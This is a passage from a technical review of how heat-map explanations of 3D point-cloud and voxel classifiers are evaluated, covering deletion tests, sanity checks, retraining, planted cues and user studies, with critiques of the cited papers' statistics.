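Gradients and critical points are at a disadvantage in this test, as Levi and Gilboa point out. Once all the critical points have been deleted, the remaining points have equal scores, so their order is arbitrary. In *Learning to Sample*, about 42% of a shape's points were critical for a simple PointNet. If the share was similar here, the order was arbitrary between 42% and 90% deletion, which is 60% of the range tested. The result therefore shows that these scores rank a whole shape poorly, but it is weaker evidence of whether their top points are the right ones.

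### Fresh scores after each deletion

Scores calculated all at once ignore how points depend on one another, so Zheng and colleagues recomputed the scores as they removed points.

In the earlier four-point example, P3 has a zero gradient until P1 is deleted and P3 supplies the two maxima that P1 had supplied. A test that recomputes the scores would delete P3 next, whereas a test that keeps the original scores might delete the unimportant P4. Recomputing therefore finds the points that replace deleted ones.

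*InfoCons* measured how much this matters for DGCNN on ModelNet40:

| Method | Maps calculated | Accuracy after losing 500 points | Seconds per shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC saliency map | 1 | 89.87% | 0.05 |
| | 20 | 79.86% | 0.85 |
| InfoCons | 1 | 73.50% | 0.01 |
| | 10 | 69.08% | 0.17 |
| | 20 | 63.70% | 0.29 |
| FBI | 1 | 75.08% | 0.01 |
| LIME-3D, 100 samples | 1 | 67.99% | 0.54 |
| LIME-3D, 1,000 samples | 1 | 45.22% | 4.54 |

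Deleting points in twenty rounds instead of one lowered accuracy by about ten more percentage points for both methods tested both ways. For the PC saliency map, the effect was clear only with twenty rounds. The same DGCNN design scores about 92% on complete shapes, so deleting 500 points chosen from a single saliency map hardly reduced accuracy. Without a result for random deletion, we can't tell whether the single map did better than chance.

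Recomputing can also reverse a ranking. With one map each, LIME-3D with 100 samples does more damage than InfoCons (67.99% against 73.50%). With 20 rounds, InfoCons does more damage (63.70%) and still takes about half the time. LIME-3D with 1,000 samples does far more damage than either, but it takes 4.5 seconds.

The fairest test of what a user would see compares single maps. On that basis InfoCons beats FBI by only 1.6 percentage points, a small return for training a second network. (*InfoCons* describes FBI as an average of each point's features instead of a sum.)

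The number of rounds may also help explain why the same method lowers DGCNN's accuracy much more in one paper than in another. Zheng and colleagues reduced it to 64.2% by deleting 200 points with 40 successive saliency maps. In *InfoCons*, deleting 500 points in 20 rounds left it at 79.86%. The plotted tests in *InfoCons* remove ten points per round. If the 500-point test did the same, its 20 rounds would cover only the first 200 points, and the last map would have to rank the other 300. The two DGCNNs may also have been trained differently.

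### The 2026 benchmark

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability* tests both voxels and point clouds. It uses a VoxNet with 81.2% accuracy on ModelNet40 for voxels, and a PointNet++ with 84.5% accuracy on the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN for point clouds. The four methods tested are plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. The benchmark excludes LIME because it was too slow and because its explanations come from an approximation of the network.

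The benchmark gives each map three scores. "Correctness" is the average drop in the network's confidence when the top-ranked tenth of the input is removed, then the top two tenths, and so on. "Completeness" is the average confidence when only the top-ranked parts remain. "Preservation score" is a clearer term for this, because completeness is also the name of an unrelated property of integrated gradients. "Compactness" measures how little of the input a map highlights.

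#### Two different winners

The paper contradicts itself about the main result. Its results section ranks Grad-CAM highest for correctness on all three data sets and occlusion lowest, but its discussion puts integrated gradients and occlusion first. The table of averages matches the discussion for voxels, where Grad-CAM came last of the four methods by a wide margin (0.418, against 0.755 for integrated gradients). The pattern on the chest scans was the same.

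For point clouds, the table matches neither account. Integrated gradients ranked first and occlusion last, but they differed by only 0.04. The results section also gives integrated gradients a correctness of 0.35 to 0.40, about half the table's figure for voxels. It gives the method preservation scores of 0.55 to 0.60 for point clouds, while the table gives 0.10. The numbers may come from different versions of the experiment. The table is more credible because the discussion relies on it and the statistical tests also found large differences between Grad-CAM and the other three methods on voxels.

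#### How many shapes?

The number of shapes is also unclear. The paper reports at most five per class and roughly 200 per data set, but five per class gives 200 only for ModelNet40, which has 40 classes. It gives 75 for the 15 classes of ScanObjectNN and 20 for the four classes of chest scans.

The published statistics point to yet another set of numbers. For a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ, the usual effect size η² depends on the test statistic *H*, the number of groups *k* and the total number of measurements *n*:

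$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k}$$

For correctness on ModelNet40, *H* is 601.06 and η² is 0.243, with five groups because the benchmark adds another network's built-in attention maps. Solving for *n* gives about 2,460 maps, or roughly 490 per method. The same calculation gives about 136 per method for ScanObjectNN and 31 for the chest scans. Either the benchmark used more shapes than it reports or it counted some of them several times. Repeated counting would make the results look more certain than they are.

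#### Empty cells and a pile of points

Grad-CAM may score poorly on voxels because it ranks empty cells highly, and emptying a cell that is already empty changes nothing. If each step deletes a tenth of all cells, not just of the occupied ones, as the published procedure suggests, then the first step on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid covers 3,277 cells, about twice as many as a typical object occupies. With a map that ranked every occupied cell above every empty one, that step would erase the whole object, and the map would get nearly the best possible score regardless of how it ordered the occupied cells.

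The compactness figures support this explanation. Compactness is the number of cells with at least half the maximum attribution, divided by the number of occupied cells. Grad-CAM averaged 21.8, so most of the cells it highlighted must have been empty. Integrated gradients, whose baseline was an empty grid, scored 0.05. The voxel test therefore seems to measure largely how well each method avoids empty space.

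On point clouds, the preservation scores are of almost no use for comparing the methods. All four methods scored between 0.101 and 0.104, and the statistical test found no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.9998). This may be because the benchmark sets removed points to zero, which piles them up at the centre of the shape. Suppose PointNet++ gave the right class only chance-level confidence (1 in 15) at every step until the last, when the complete shape was restored and confidence rose to 85%. Any map would then have a preservation score of 0.10. The narrow range of correctness scores on point clouds could have the same explanation, if confidence collapsed at the first step no matter which points were moved.

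#### Compact maps

Compactness depends only on the map, and a map that highlights one random point is maximally compact, but the figures still help describe how the maps look. At the half-maximum threshold, integrated gradients highlighted 0.11% of the points in a ScanObjectNN shape, or about one of its 1,024 points. Plain gradients highlighted about two points, occlusion 49 and Grad-CAM 100. Maps from either gradient method will therefore show one or two bright dots on a dark object, unless the software changes the colour scale.

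The paper describes low values at the fixed threshold as a sign of a focused map, but the caption of its chart describes high values that way. Under the formula, low values indicate a focused map. A second version of the measure, with an adaptive threshold, gave Grad-CAM an average of 51.6 on voxels, but the paper calls that version unstable.

### Which results recur

Integrated gradients beat plain gradients in every highest-first comparison that included both: once in the flipping test, on all four of Levi and Gilboa's networks, and on both of the benchmark's shape classifiers. The margin on the benchmark's point-cloud classifier was only 0.006. Three separate research groups found this ranking, which is the most consistent in the literature.

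The order of the two methods reverses in the preservation test, where plain gradients scored 0.741 on voxels and integrated gradients scored 0.684. This may be because integrated gradients keep their sign. An occupied cell that counts against the class ranks below all the empty cells, so it is restored last, and the network has to classify a shape with holes until then. The benchmark's plain gradients avoid this problem because they use absolute values.

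LIME-3D also did well, placing first in three of the six comparisons that included it and second in the other three. Two of its wins, both on DGCNN, came in tests by researchers promoting a different method, and no other method in the table has done that. Its success is partly expected, because LIME-3D fits its coefficients to the scores of shapes with missing pieces, and a deletion test measures those same scores.

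Single PC saliency maps did poorly in both papers that tested them. They did slightly better than plain gradients on PointNet, equally well on DGCNN and much worse on PointNet++. Occlusion ranked second on voxels but last on point clouds, and FBI ranked a clear first on PointNet but a distant second on DGCNN.

The results above include nine highest-first or flipping comparisons from the four papers that propose or adapt a method, counting each network separately. The paper's own method won seven of them. LIME-3D won the other two, both on DGCNN, in Levi and Gilboa's test and in *InfoCons*. Such a record can arise without cheating, because researchers choose the network, the number of points to remove, the way of removing them and the settings of the rival methods, and each of these choices can change how the methods rank.

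Deletion results also depend on how smooth the map is. APE, FBI and LIME-3D with 128 superpoints give neighbouring points similar or identical values, so deleting their top points removes whole regions. Plain gradients scatter their high values, so deleting those points mostly thins the surface, which point networks tolerate well. Random deletion also thins the surface, so it is a weak baseline for a smooth map. Deleting random regions of the same size would be a stronger baseline and would show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right region.

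## Whether the tests show the model's reasoning

A deletion test shows that a network's output changes when certain points are removed. Inferring from this that the network relied on those points when it classified the intact shape can be wrong for several reasons.

### Damage from the gap itself

When DGCNN mislabels a chair after 500 points are removed, the cause may be the lost evidence, or it may be that the remaining shape is unlike anything in the training data. *InfoCons* acknowledges that, on its own measure, a larger fall in accuracy may come from deletions that push the shape "off the data manifold", outside the range of normal shapes. The paper raises this caveat right after reporting that LIME-3D beat its method, but the caveat applies equally to its own second-place result.

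Suppose, as a simplification, that deleting part of a shape lowers the network's score through two effects that add together: the loss of evidence and the strangeness of the remaining shape. Deleting the top corner of a chair's back lowers the score by 1 through lost evidence and 5 through strangeness, while deleting the seat lowers it by 3 and 1. The total falls are 6 and 4, so a map that ranks the corner first does better on the test, although the seat supplied three times as much evidence. Nobody can observe the two effects separately, because the network outputs only one score.

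The best reply to this objection is to delete the same number of the lowest-ranked points. That also leaves an incomplete shape, so if accuracy hardly changes, incompleteness alone can't explain the drop caused by deleting the highest-ranked points. This doesn't fully answer the version of the objection in *InfoCons*, which concerns where the deleted points are. Losing a corner changes the outline, while losing part of a flat panel may not, so one deletion can leave a less familiar shape than the other. Training the network on shapes with missing pieces would make both kinds familiar, but the test would then apply to a different network from the one that needed explaining.

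### Explaining and testing with the same operation

LIME-3D fits its coefficients to the scores of shapes with discarded superpoints, and the flipping test then discards points in the order of those coefficients. Tan and Kotthaus present using the same discarding step for both explaining and checking as an advantage, but they admit that methods like LIME treat each part as independent and so produce unlikely combinations. If PointNet reacts oddly to holes, LIME-3D's coefficients will reflect those reactions, which will then count as successes in the test. A gradient doesn't get this advantage because it is computed on the complete shape. The 500-point test in *InfoCons* matches LIME-3D's sampling even more closely, since it leaves about half of each shape, as a typical LIME-3D sample does.

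Sharing the operation doesn't guarantee a high score, though. KernelSHAP discards the same superpoints and fits the same kind of model, yet it did much worse in the flipping test.

A defender of LIME-3D could also argue that its fitting and its test should overlap. If "important" means that removing a part lowers the score, the best explanation is the one that best predicts those drops. That is consistent, but it makes faithfulness depend on how parts are removed, and Chen and colleagues' results show that the ranking of two maps can reverse when parts are smoothed instead of deleted. A fairer test would fit LIME-3D by discarding superpoints, then evaluate it by smoothing parts or swapping in patches. If LIME-3D still ranked first, circularity would be a poor explanation of its success.

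### Spare parts

Many points in a cloud describe the same piece of surface. *InfoCons*, for example, removes a shape's critical points, finds the critical points of what is left, and repeats this to get four layers, each of which still has some geometric structure. Mulawade and colleagues show a chair that keeps its structure after they move one whole segment to the centre. Deleting one of many equivalent points therefore reveals little. Deleting hundreds at once deals with redundancy between points, but not with redundancy between parts.

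A network might compute its score for "chair" as ten times its largest leg feature. If the front leg has a feature of 0.9, the back leg 0.8, and everything else 0, the front leg alone sets the score of 9. A map that marks only the front leg describes this calculation correctly, but deleting that leg lowers the score only to 8. The back leg contributed nothing to the prediction, yet a map that marks both legs does much better in the deletion test because deleting both lowers the score to 0.

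The second map is still useful to an engineer who wants to know how much of a chair a scanner can miss before the robot fails to recognise it. But it shows what would destroy a score, which is the same as what produced the score only when no part of the shape can replace another.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that changes the network instead of deleting parts of the input. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and recomputed the map at each stage. They compared each new map with the original using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a second version, they trained a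 network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

On photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave more even maps for PointNet++ than plain gradients did, but it might have given similar maps for an untrained PointNet++.

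A bird remained recognisable in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values, but fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps are zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the weights are, which is why the object's outline remains.

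Adebayo and colleagues found this effect especially strong for digits on an empty background, and voxel grids are also mostly empty. If empty cells have the value 0, a masked gradient map of a cup will show the cup and its handle even when the network is untrained, and a person judging by eye might well approve of it. The problem is worse for point clouds, because every map of a point cloud shows the object, even when the colours are meaningless.

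The checks also bear on the edges and corners that voxel studies keep finding. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter *w*, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient of its output *S* at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where *a* is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge stands out even if *w* is random. The argument carries over to 3 × 3 × 3 filters: cells in the middle of a flat panel have identical surroundings and identical gradients, and cells at its edges don't. Some of the contrast between edges and flat surfaces could therefore appear without any training.

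The randomisation check would take minutes to run on a shape classifier, but nobody seems to have published one for heat maps of a point-cloud classifier, and none of the voxel studies described so far reports the result of one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both versions of the check to networks for a different task, locating objects.

Tan and Kotthaus knew of the check but did not use it, arguing that it tends to favour gradient methods and can only show that an explanation is invalid. The first objection is odd, because guided backpropagation is a gradient method and it failed the check. The second is correct, since a map that gave each point a random number computed from the weights would easily pass. The check is still worth running because it can expose bad maps.

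### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in 2019. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that it was meant to close the gap between the training data and the altered test data. The procedure deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because this network was trained on images altered in the same way, if its accuracy is still low, the deleted pixels held information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones.

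ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the one that needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR indicates which features matter in a data set more than which features a particular model uses. Suppose a network recognises chairs only by their legs, and a perfect map marks the legs. When ROAR deletes the legs and trains a new network, that network can learn to use seats and reach the same accuracy, so the perfect map gets a bad score.

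*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that accuracy falls only after every relevant pixel has been deleted, and that the result depends on the coordinates used for deletion. With 3D shapes, the gaps left by deletion could also reveal the label, because the PC saliency map uses the correct label. If chairs always lost their seats and tables their corners, the retrained network could learn to identify them by the gaps.

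Nobody seems to have used ROAR to compare heat maps of 3D shape classifiers. The closest study, by Tan, removed chosen features from every training shape, retrained the model and took the change in accuracy as the features' importance, according to Mulawade and colleagues. The features weren't chosen using a heat map, so the study measured their importance in the data set and didn't test an explanation. Computing time may be one reason for the lack of studies. At the 4.5 seconds per shape that *InfoCons* measured, LIME-3D would need about 15 hours to map all of ModelNet40, and each deletion level would then require a newly trained network.

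### Similar maps from different networks

*InfoCons* compares the 200 highest-scoring points for four networks of three types. In the PC saliency maps, these points formed similar clusters at the corners of the shape for all four networks. The paper calls such explanations model-independent.

This resembles a randomisation check, but it uses a second trained network instead of a scrambled one. That makes the result harder to interpret, because all four may really rely on the same corners. But the similarity may also come from the saliency formula, whose distance factor favours outer points so strongly that even with random gradients, most of the highest scores would lie on the outer parts. Computing the map with scrambled weights, both with and without the distance factor, would show how much of the similarity comes from the formula.

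The InfoCons maps differ between networks, and InfoCons treats this as a sign that the maps are faithful. But a separate explainer was trained for each network and attached to a layer with anywhere from 64 to 1,024 points. The separate training or the different layer sizes could make the maps differ even if the networks used the same parts of a shape.

Maps can also differ between near-identical networks. In *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained DGCNN and two other networks on scientific point clouds, ten times for each data set, changing only the random seed. Explanations computed after training varied greatly between copies, even when the copies were accurate. Computing a plain gradient on a trained network involves no randomness, so the variation in gradient maps must come from the networks. Averaging the maps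 over several copies brought them closer to the points that determine the label. The averaged map is therefore useful for learning about the task, but it doesn't explain any individual network.

### Four holes or eight

Tayyub and colleagues studied a case where part of the answer is known. They trained networks to distinguish four-hole flanges (157 files) from eight-hole ones (280 files); flanges are rings used to bolt pipes together. APE's maps for DGCNN consistently marked only five of the eight holes. For PointNet++, the map of a four-hole flange marked the solid spaces between the holes.

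They consider five holes a sensible choice, presumably because a part with five holes can't be a four-hole part. That makes sense if the network counts holes, but it could tell the parts apart without counting. If the holes are evenly spaced, two neighbours 45 degrees apart already rule out a four-hole flange, whose holes are 90 degrees apart. If all the flanges have the same orientation, a single hole where a four-hole flange has none is enough.

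If the flange is otherwise symmetrical, nothing in its shape singles out five of eight identical holes either. The network may respond more strongly to some positions than to others, as DGCNN apparently did with the fronts of bottles and cones in Levi and Gilboa's maps. Or APE may have lost three holes when it merged and rescaled its values. Filling in holes, three at a time, would separate these possibilities:

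| If DGCNN … | Fill the three unmarked holes | Fill three marked holes |
|---|---|---|
| needs any five holes | Still "eight" | Still "eight" |
| relies on the five marked positions | Score hardly changes | Score falls |
| uses all eight about equally | Score falls | Score falls about as much |

In the first case, filling a fourth hole should change the output. If DGCNN still output "eight" for a ring with no holes, its output would depend on something else, perhaps the ring's proportions.

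Tayyub and colleagues write that PointNet++ has learned to detect the absence of holes, which they label an incorrect focus. But a four-hole flange differs from an eight-hole one in having solid metal where the extra holes would be, so the map may be faithful to the model's reasoning even if it looks wrong.

The marks between the holes could also be a product of the method. Because APE assigns a whole group's evidence to its centre, a centre in the metal may receive evidence that comes from the rim of a nearby hole. Filling the four real holes would test this. The score for "four" should fall if the network relies on the rims, and stay about the same if it relies on the metal between the holes. Drilling four holes in the marked spaces would be less informative, because that would make an eight-hole flange, which any accurate network should relabel. Tayyub and colleagues report neither experiment.

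### Cues planted on purpose

It is unclear from the flanges what the networks used. *PointMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) removed most of that doubt by training on shapes with a known cue. In ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, it added a letter made of points to every training shape in a class, such as an "I" for desks. The letters had 1, 50, 100 or 256 points. PointNet's accuracy was about 100% on test shapes with the letters. Without them, it dropped to the level of random guessing, even when the cue was a single point next to an object of 2,048 points.

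So we know in advance that a correct heat map for this network should show the letter in red and leave the desk nearly blank. But Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues wanted to make classifiers resist such cues, and didn't score any existing explanation method. Their method, PointMask, learns to hide points before they reach PointNet. After training with 256-point letters, it reached 76% accuracy on shapes without letters, compared with 42% for a PointNet trained with randomly hidden points.

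No one appears to have scored gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME-3D on these shapes. A simple score would be the share of a map's top 256 points that belong to a 256-point letter, which would be about 11% for a random map. The test needs a control, because the PC saliency map, for instance, would favour any letter far from the centre. The same shape, with its letter, should therefore also be given to a PointNet trained without letters. A good map should highlight the letter much more for a PointNet trained with them. A map that finds an isolated letter might still fail on a chair, where the evidence is spread over several connected parts.

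In some other point-cloud data sets, the relevant points are known from science. Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022) assembled four such data sets from particle physics and biochemistry in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*. The relevant points in one are the atoms of two chemical groups, and in another they are the traces that muons from a rare decay leave in a detector.

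Zhu and colleagues tried thirteen explanation methods on these data and separated two things that a map might find. "Decisive" points determine the correct label. "Sensitive" points are the ones the network's output depends on, which they define as the subset *C*ₛ of the cloud *C* that maximises

$$\big|f(C)-f(C\setminus C_s)\big|-\big|f(C)-f(C_s)\big|$$

The first term is large if removing the subset changes the output, and the second is small if the subset alone preserves the output. Methods applied after training generally matched the sensitive points well but the decisive ones poorly.

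The maps may still be faithful, because a network can reach the right label in some other way, and a faithful map should then show what the network used. A known label rule is therefore a weaker test of faithfulness than a planted letter, because an experiment confirmed that the network used the letter, but none confirmed that it used the rule. The agreement with sensitive points is also weaker evidence than it seems, because those points are defined by removal, which has the same problems as deletion tests.

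### What a sufficiency guarantee covers

MiSS searches for a small set of superpoints that keeps the prediction unchanged. Its explicit guarantee is that the prediction stays the same under Xing and Lagniez's random patches with at least a probability that the user chooses. The strict version would require the prediction to stay the same under every possible change to the rest of the shape, which they can't check by querying a network.

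The guarantee is statistical and holds for one shape, one division into superpoints and one way of replacing them. Xing and Lagniez tried several values for the strength of the replacement and chose 0.4 for ModelNet40 and 1.0 for ShapeNet. If adding superpoints can sometimes spoil a prediction, checking removals one at a time shows only that no single superpoint can be dropped on its own. They warn against treating a set of superpoints as causal evidence, a description of the network's internal units or a safety certificate.

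Their caution is justified because a part can be sufficient without having been used. Suppose the network that scores a chair by its largest leg feature predicts "chair" whenever the score is at least 5. If the replacement patches contain nothing like a leg, keeping only the back leg gives a score of 8, so the prediction doesn't change. The back leg is as small a set as the front leg, so MiSS could return either. The guarantee would hold for the back leg, even though only the front leg determined the original score.

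## What people can learn from the explanations

Even a faithful heat map is of little use if people can't read it. Researchers disagree about what makes a heat map of a 3D shape readable, and about whether readability should count in its favour.

### Whole parts or scattered edges

Gradient maps of point clouds mostly mark edges and corners. Tan and Kotthaus object that such maps lack semantics, since a few red dots along a chair's outline don't correspond to anything a person would name. Their flipping score for LIME-3D rose as they divided shapes into more superpoints, but they settled on 128, partly because they found maps of single points harder to understand. Tayyub and colleagues also prefer maps that colour whole parts.

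Mulawade and colleagues offer a better argument, based on shapes rather than readers. They argue that an explanation should use sets of points, because only a set can be flat, round or leg-shaped. This is right, but it doesn't show that the sets should be named parts, since the rim of a tabletop is also a set of points with a clear structure.

One obvious reply to all three is that a network may really rely on edges. Chen and colleagues' smoothing experiment gave some evidence of this for PointConv, and *Do Point Cloud Models Learn Object Contour Features?* reports that networks built like PointNet learn object contours in their intermediate layers. A network could learn contours without basing its final answer on them, but this finding makes it less likely that an edge map is a failure of the explanation method.

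If the network relies on edges, a map of whole parts can mislead. Suppose a tabletop has 400 points, 60 of them on the rim, and the network uses only the rim. Each rim point should get an attribution of 0.01, and the other 340 points should get zero. A map of parts gives the tabletop the total, 0.6, and colors all 400 points the same shade of red. An engineer might wrongly conclude that a scanner can miss the rim as long as it captures most of the surface.

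Tayyub and colleagues count it as a strength that APE, their version of Grad-CAM for point clouds, highlights meaningful parts "regardless of the network architecture". This could equally be a weakness, because a method that always highlights parts would do so even for a network that relied on edges. APE's output does depend on the network, though, since its chair maps differed between PointNet and DGCNN.

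Software could avoid some of the conflict by calculating attributions for each point and grouping them only for display. A note that 60 of the 400 points account for the whole 0.6 would prevent the engineer's mistake. But this works only if the point scores are right, and single-point scores don't capture the effect of removing a whole tabletop, which is a reason besides readability to use larger units.

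### Two objects in one cloud

Tayyub and colleagues tested their maps on people. They trained a PointNet++ to recognise six classes (chair, bike, table, plane, car and skateboard) in point clouds that contained two objects side by side, with a gap between them. They computed a heat map for one of the two classes. For example, in a cloud with a plane and a car, the map for "plane" should highlight the plane.

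Participants looked at a map and answered the question "which object demonstrate a better separation of object segments?" They were correct if they named the object whose class the map explained. The share of correct answers was 0.72 for APE, 0.51 for gradients and 0.44 for the PC saliency map.

With two objects to choose from, guessing would give 0.5, so APE's maps helped people find the right object, while the gradient maps seem to have been no help. The main paper leaves the details to a supplement and doesn't give the number of answers, which affects how to interpret the 0.44. It would be an ordinary result of guessing if there were 100 answers, but with 1,000 it would mean that the PC saliency maps drew people towards the wrong object.

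The distance factor in the PC saliency map could explain its poor result. The method measures distances from the median position of all the points. For two objects of similar size, this position lies in or near the gap between them, so the factor gives more weight to the far ends of both objects, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

The wording of the question probably also helped APE. The question is about the separation of segments, not which object the map explains, and APE's maps consist of broad coloured regions. Plain gradients leave nearly every point at the bottom of the scale, so neither object would appear to have separate segments.

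The test is useful for identifying methods that produce the same map for every class. Such a method, FBI for example, would score exactly 0.5 if each object was the target equally often. But telling a plane from a car is much easier than explaining why the network recognised the plane. A map with the entire plane in red and the entire car in blue would get a perfect score without showing whether the wings, the nose or the tail mattered. A program could achieve this without access to the classifier's internals, by separating the two objects and colouring the one with the requested name.

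This test also doesn't need people, because a computer could add up the attributions on each object and check which total is larger. Finding out whether a map helps someone understand or predict the network does require people, but the study didn't ask its participants to do either.

### Explanations with examples

*XSPLAIN* (Galus, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) instead shows people similar objects from the training data. Its classifier works on Gaussian splats, which describe an object as a collection of blurry ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. It also accepts ordinary point clouds.

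The network computes features for each ellipsoid much as PointNet does for each point. It then divides the space around the object into 7 × 7 × 7 cells, keeps the maximum of each feature within each cell, and averages over the cells. One layer of weights *W* turns the averages *z* into class scores. After training, a second step rotates the 256 features with a matrix *U*, chosen so that each rotated feature stands out as much as possible in the cell where it is strongest. Reversing the rotation in the weights leaves every score unchanged:

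$$(WU^{T})(Uz)=Wz$$

To explain a prediction, XSPLAIN selects the rotated features that add most to the class score and shows the cell where each is strongest. It displays each cell next to prototypes, the training objects in which the same feature reaches its highest values. For a pair of headphones, one row of the explanation might show the headband next to headbands from the training set.

Galus and colleagues asked 51 people to compare these explanations with heat maps from LIME and from PointSHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Forty of the participants rated their machine-learning experience as intermediate or advanced, but 43 had little or no experience of 3D modelling. Each person saw three objects, chose the best of three explanations for each, and rated on a four-level scale how confident each explanation made them that the classification was correct. The choices were as follows:

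| Object | LIME | PointSHAP | XSPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 16 | 26 |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 25 |
| Third | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Total | 28 (18.3%) | 51 (33.3%) | 74 (48.4%) |

XSPLAIN was chosen most often for every object, although for the third the choices didn't differ significantly from an even split. Its lead over LIME is convincing, but its lead over PointSHAP is less so. The published *p*-value of 0.007 for the comparison with PointSHAP matches a calculation that treats the 74 choices for XSPLAIN and the 51 for PointSHAP as coming from two separate groups of people, but the same people chose between the methods, and choosing one meant rejecting the other. XSPLAIN received 59% of the 125 choices that went to either method, and a test of that split gives a *p*-value of about 0.05. That test still doesn't account for each person having chosen three times.

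The preference was strongest among the 14 advanced participants, who chose XSPLAIN 26 times out of 42. The paper says that the 26 intermediate participants also leaned toward XSPLAIN, but by its own counts they chose PointSHAP slightly more often (32 times, against 30 for XSPLAIN).

The confidence ratings give even less support. They didn't differ significantly between the methods when averaged over the three objects (*p* = 0.15), and XSPLAIN beat LIME only on the second object, by about one level. The paper's claim that XSPLAIN provides "user trust" therefore rests mainly on which pictures people preferred. More confidence helps only when the classifier is right, and the study didn't measure whether any of the explanations helped people tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

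### What the preference for XSPLAIN means

XSPLAIN was always method C, and its display included training examples, which the heat maps lacked. Participants may have preferred it because they liked the examples. A useful control would keep XSPLAIN's layout but fill it with random training objects from the predicted class. If people liked that version just as much, their preference would not show how well XSPLAIN explains the network.

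The examples can also give the false impression that the network classifies an object by comparing it with them. XSPLAIN's network computes the class score from its features, and the program looks up the matching training objects afterwards. Some earlier prototype networks for images do calculate the score from an input's similarity to stored examples.

Each row of examples also shows only a small part of a cell's activity. Galus and colleagues measure how far one feature dominates its strongest cell by dividing the feature's value there by the length of the cell's feature vector, so 100% would mean that no other feature was active. On ShapeNet point clouds, the rotation raised this figure from 13.0% to 22.5%. Even with this improvement, a feature that a reader has labelled "headband" shares its cell with many others.

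In the paper's deletion tests, masking the five most active cells lowered accuracy by 6.82% on a set of toys and 6.13% on another data set. The network got some evidence from these cells, but it classified most objects correctly without them.

A more direct check was available. Because the network averages over cells and then applies a single layer of weights, the score for class *k* is an exact sum with one term for each of the 343 cells:

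$$y_k=\frac{1}{343}\sum_{v=1}^{343} w_k\cdot h_v$$

Here *h*ᵥ is the feature vector of cell *v*, and *w*ₖ holds the weights for the class. These terms are exactly what each cell added to the final score. They don't show how the score would change if the cell were empty, because PointNet-style alignment networks take the whole shape as input. Comparing all three explanations with these terms would have shown which one best matched the network's arithmetic, and whether people preferred the least accurate one.

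XSPLAIN uses a training penalty that bears on the dispute about parts and edges. The penalty discourages strong features in cells that contain few ellipsoids, so that the network responds less to stray outliers and more to solid regions. If this works, an explanation can become easier to read without becoming less faithful, because the penalty changes the network itself and not just how the software draws the map.

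A better human study would have participants predict the network's output instead of saying which explanations they prefer. They could see a heat map of a chair, then the same chair without its back, and predict whether the network would still classify it as a chair. If they predicted no better than people who had seen only the chair, the map would not have helped them understand the network, even if they liked it.

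### The bathtub with a tap

Engineers would most like to use explanations to find out why a classifier makes mistakes. Tan and Kotthaus suggest using LIME-3D for this. Its maps score groups of points by their effect on the class score, and they show these maps for several ModelNet40 shapes that PointNet misclassified. They conclude that "misdirected attention" caused most of the errors.

Two of the examples are bathtubs with taps, and in both, the tap has the highest attribution for the wrong class. Tan and Kotthaus write that the tap caused PointNet to neglect the tub itself. They believe this happened because very few bathtubs in the training data have taps.

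The map supports much less than that. It shows that LIME-3D gave the tap the largest coefficient, but PointNet might have misclassified these tubs without their taps too, perhaps because the tubs have an unusual shape. The map also contains no information about the training data, and Tan and Kotthaus don't report how many of the training bathtubs have taps. Even if the tap did cause the error, it might be because taps are common in the class PointNet predicted, not because they are rare on bathtubs.

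Gupta and colleagues interpreted a highlighted tap as a distinctive part of a bathtub, though for a different network. It is easy to think of a plausible reason for the highlighting whether the classifier was right or wrong.

PointNet classified the flower pots, each of which contains a plant, as "plant". Tan and Kotthaus say that the network focused on the plant and that the pot counted against the correct label, "flower pot". According to the caption, however, all the maps show contributions to the predicted class. A negative attribution on the pot would then mean that the pot counted against "plant", as we would expect if the network had learned what pots look like. The map may therefore show a close decision between two recognisable objects rather than a failure to notice the pot.

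Tan and Kotthaus report no experiment in which they edited these shapes or retrained PointNet, and nobody else seems to have followed up the cases. The Lamarr Institute's *Explainability Methods for Point Clouds II* notes that attributions have no ground truth to compare them with, and that explanations of single objects can't show how a model behaves on a whole data set. Both problems apply here, but with CAD models an experiment could get around them:

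1. Run LIME-3D again with new random samples, to see whether the tap still comes first.
2. Remove the tap from each misclassified bathtub, resample the shape to 1,024 points and classify it again. As a control, remove a patch of the same size from the rim. If only removing the tap restores the label "bathtub", the error depended on the tap.
3. Add taps to bathtubs that PointNet classifies correctly, and add plain boxes of the same size to copies of them. If the taps cause many more errors than the boxes, taps mislead the network in general.
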